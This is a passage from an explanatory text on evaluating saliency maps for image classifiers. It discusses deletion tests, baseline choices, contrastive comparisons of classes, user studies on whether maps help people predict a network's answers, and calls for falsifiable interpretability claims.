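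Suppose "Labrador retriever" has a probability of 0.9. Deleting the 10%, 20% and 30% of pixels that score highest on map A lowers it to 0.3, 0.1 and 0. With map B, it falls to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.13 for map A and 0.57 for map B, so map A does better because its average is lower. In an insertion test, a higher average is better.

The probability may also fall only because a photograph with blacked-out patches is unlike the training data. This problem is why integrated gradients was based on axioms. A method called ROAR addresses it by retraining the classifier on the damaged photographs after each round of removal. But the retrained classifier is a different network. If ears and snouts both identify a Labrador, it can learn to use the snouts once the ears are removed, and its accuracy will stay high even if the original network depended on the ears.

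Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) raise another objection in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Removing pixels means replacing them with a baseline value, and the choice of baseline favours methods that use the same one. For example, a test that blackens pixels would favour integrated gradients with a black baseline.

A random control helps to separate the loss of a cue from general damage. *AnswerMap* (2026) uses one to test maps for vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. It deletes the highest-scoring eighth of each picture and counts how many previously correct answers change. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, the results for one model were:

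| Region deleted | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring according to AnswerMap | 53% |
| Highest-scoring according to occlusion | 49% |
| Highest-scoring according to a gradient-based method | 37% |
| Highest-scoring according to the model's attention weights | 19% |
| Random | 8% |

Blurring the region instead of turning it grey gave nearly the same results, so damage alone can't explain the effect of the better maps. The test is most convincing for questions like these, where the answer is written in one place and a person couldn't answer either if it were deleted. On GQA, a set of more general questions, AnswerMap's regions changed 22% of the answers and random regions changed 4.5%.

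### Different questions need different maps

A map can pass a deletion test without showing why the network chose a Labrador over a beagle, or the reverse, because the two breeds share many features. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026; first posted in November 2025) sorts the questions people use saliency maps to answer by whether they compare the network's answer with an alternative and whether they concern a single class or a group of classes.

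| | Single class | Group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative | Why a husky? | Why a dog? |
| With an alternative | Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? | Why a dog and not a cat? |

Fur texture might help separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be useless for separating dogs from cats. Someone who sees the fur highlighted without knowing which classes are being compared can easily misread the map. Spatial attribution can compare two single classes by subtracting one class's location scores from the other's, as in the dog-and-cat example. Studying what distinguishes dogs in general requires a different target, such as the combined probability of all the dog breeds.

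Elisha and colleagues found that existing tests mostly cover questions without an alternative, and they propose four new ones. One of them starts from a map of the evidence for class B over class A. It blackens the highest-scoring share α of the pixels, from 10% to 90% in steps of 10%, and computes

area under the curve of f_A(x_α) − f_B(x_α),

where x_α is the altered photograph and f_A and f_B are the probabilities of the two classes. Suppose a photograph gets 0.5 for "Labrador retriever" (A) and 0.4 for "tiger cat" (B). If blackening the marked pixels changes these to 0.8 and 0.1, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.7, which means that the map found evidence that favoured the cat. A map that had marked the dog's head would have made the gap smaller.

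This measures the right thing for a comparison, but it still depends on blackened photographs. The researchers report the same trends with blur, noise and other replacements, which suggests that the trends don't depend on using black, though all of these replacements alter the photograph.

In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, which Elisha and colleagues cite, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) make a broader criticism. They argue that the usual evaluations contain hidden assumptions and don't compare methods fairly. They also report that the maps give too little information about a network's accuracy, how its classes relate to each other, and changes to an image. These are good reasons to doubt the rankings of saliency methods. But the experiments compared methods and metrics, so they don't show whether the maps give people a false sense of understanding.

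### Predicting the answer with and without a map

Colin and colleagues tested how well people understood a classifier by asking them to predict its answers to new photographs. Participants first studied other photographs together with the classifier's answers, and most groups also saw saliency maps. They then made their predictions without maps, which could have given the answers away. The experiments involved 1,150 people, with about 30 in each group.

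The experiments used three tasks, each with two possible answers. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same experiments, identifies this network as a GoogLeNet. Another classifier sorted leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third task used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. The table shows each group's accuracy divided by that of people who saw no maps, so 1 means the maps made no difference.

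| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The Grad-CAM result for huskies and wolves is the strongest evidence here that maps can help people. Averaged over three sessions, participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 82% of the answers correctly, compared with 62% for those who had seen no maps and 50% expected from guessing. This result is also the closest to spatial attribution, because the maps came from a hidden layer of a GoogLeNet. On the leaves, all six methods helped a little, although people without maps were already right about 75% of the time.

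None of the maps helped on ImageNet, probably because they show only location. A heatmap that highlights a snowy background is enough for a viewer to conclude that the network uses the snow, but one that highlights a misclassified dog doesn't show what about the dog misled the network. On *Meta predictor*, the study's web page, Colin, Fel and colleagues similarly argue that maps show people where to look but not what the network found there. They doubt that more faithful or simpler maps would solve this. In their experiments, no measure of faithfulness predicted which maps would be useful.

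The uninformative map marked visually striking areas without using the classifier. "Sparks of Explainability" concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The results support this only weakly, since the map lowered accuracy slightly in two tasks and raised it slightly in the third.

Kares and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME. Their analysis included 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology. Each participant saw one kind of map for 12 ImageNet classes, estimated how often a ResNet50 would classify images of each class correctly, and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

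With Grad-CAM, the estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points on average. The average error was 2.2 points higher with guided backpropagation (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.2) and 3.2 points higher with LIME (1.3 to 5.1). Participants made wrong predictions for 37% of the photographs with Grad-CAM and about 3 percentage points more with LIME. These differences are small. No group worked without maps, so the study can't show whether Grad-CAM helped, only that it was better than the alternatives.

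The study's most useful result is that the usual ways of judging maps disagree. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven mathematical measures, including deletion, even though its maps hardly change when the last layer is randomized. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the three groups. Better deletion scores correlated with more accurate estimates for two of the methods, but better insertion scores correlated with less accurate estimates for LIME. Replacing experiments on people with one of these measures would therefore be risky.

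*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found that saliency maps can improve people's performance, but that null results and even harm are quite common. When the task was about the AI itself, maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong. Maps are therefore more promising for finding errors than for confirming correct answers, although the ImageNet task shows that they don't always help even when the AI is wrong.

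Recent studies don't always test prediction. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 participants which object in a photograph a heatmap marked. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate whether a map explained a decision sufficiently and whether they trusted the classification. Legibility and trust are worth measuring, but a map that neatly outlines a dog could score well on both and still leave people unable to predict what the network will do.

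### Claims that an experiment could contradict

Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, trace many of these problems to claims that are too vague to be proved wrong. Saliency maps are one of their two main examples. A striking picture makes people feel that they understand a network, whether or not the picture is faithful, and researchers who judge maps by eye can pick the ones that fit their expectations, perhaps without noticing. They argue that researchers should be more sceptical the more strongly they feel they understand.

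Morcos and Leavitt also cite the few user studies available at the time. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), maps made with LRP helped participants notice some specific features that a network was sensitive to. But according to Morcos and Leavitt, the maps made people only slightly better at predicting the network's answers to new images.

They propose sharpening a claim until it predicts the result of an experiment. Their first example, that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function, can't be disproved. The claim that such neurons exist is testable, but finding them wouldn't show that the network uses them. A better test is to predict that ablating them will lower accuracy. The strongest version predicts that ablating curve neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, and that ablating the most selective ones will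 lower it most. If combinations of neurons matter more than single neurons, silencing a combination should do more damage.

The claim that the network looks at the smiley is hard to test, but it can be sharpened in the same way into three predictions: covering the smiley will bring back the answer "bus", covering an equally large area elsewhere won't, and a plain yellow disc won't produce "bullfrog". Any of these could turn out wrong, and the last one tests what the cue is, which can't be done with the true mask. The baseball pasted onto the whale was a similar test, because the researchers had predicted which class would replace "grey whale".

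This criticism doesn't rule out using saliency maps. Morcos and Leavitt say that a method can suggest a hypothesis for other methods to test, rather than testing one itself. If a Grad-CAM map of the husky-and-wolf classifier highlights the snow, the next step is to move the same animal from snow to grass and see whether the classifier's answer changes.
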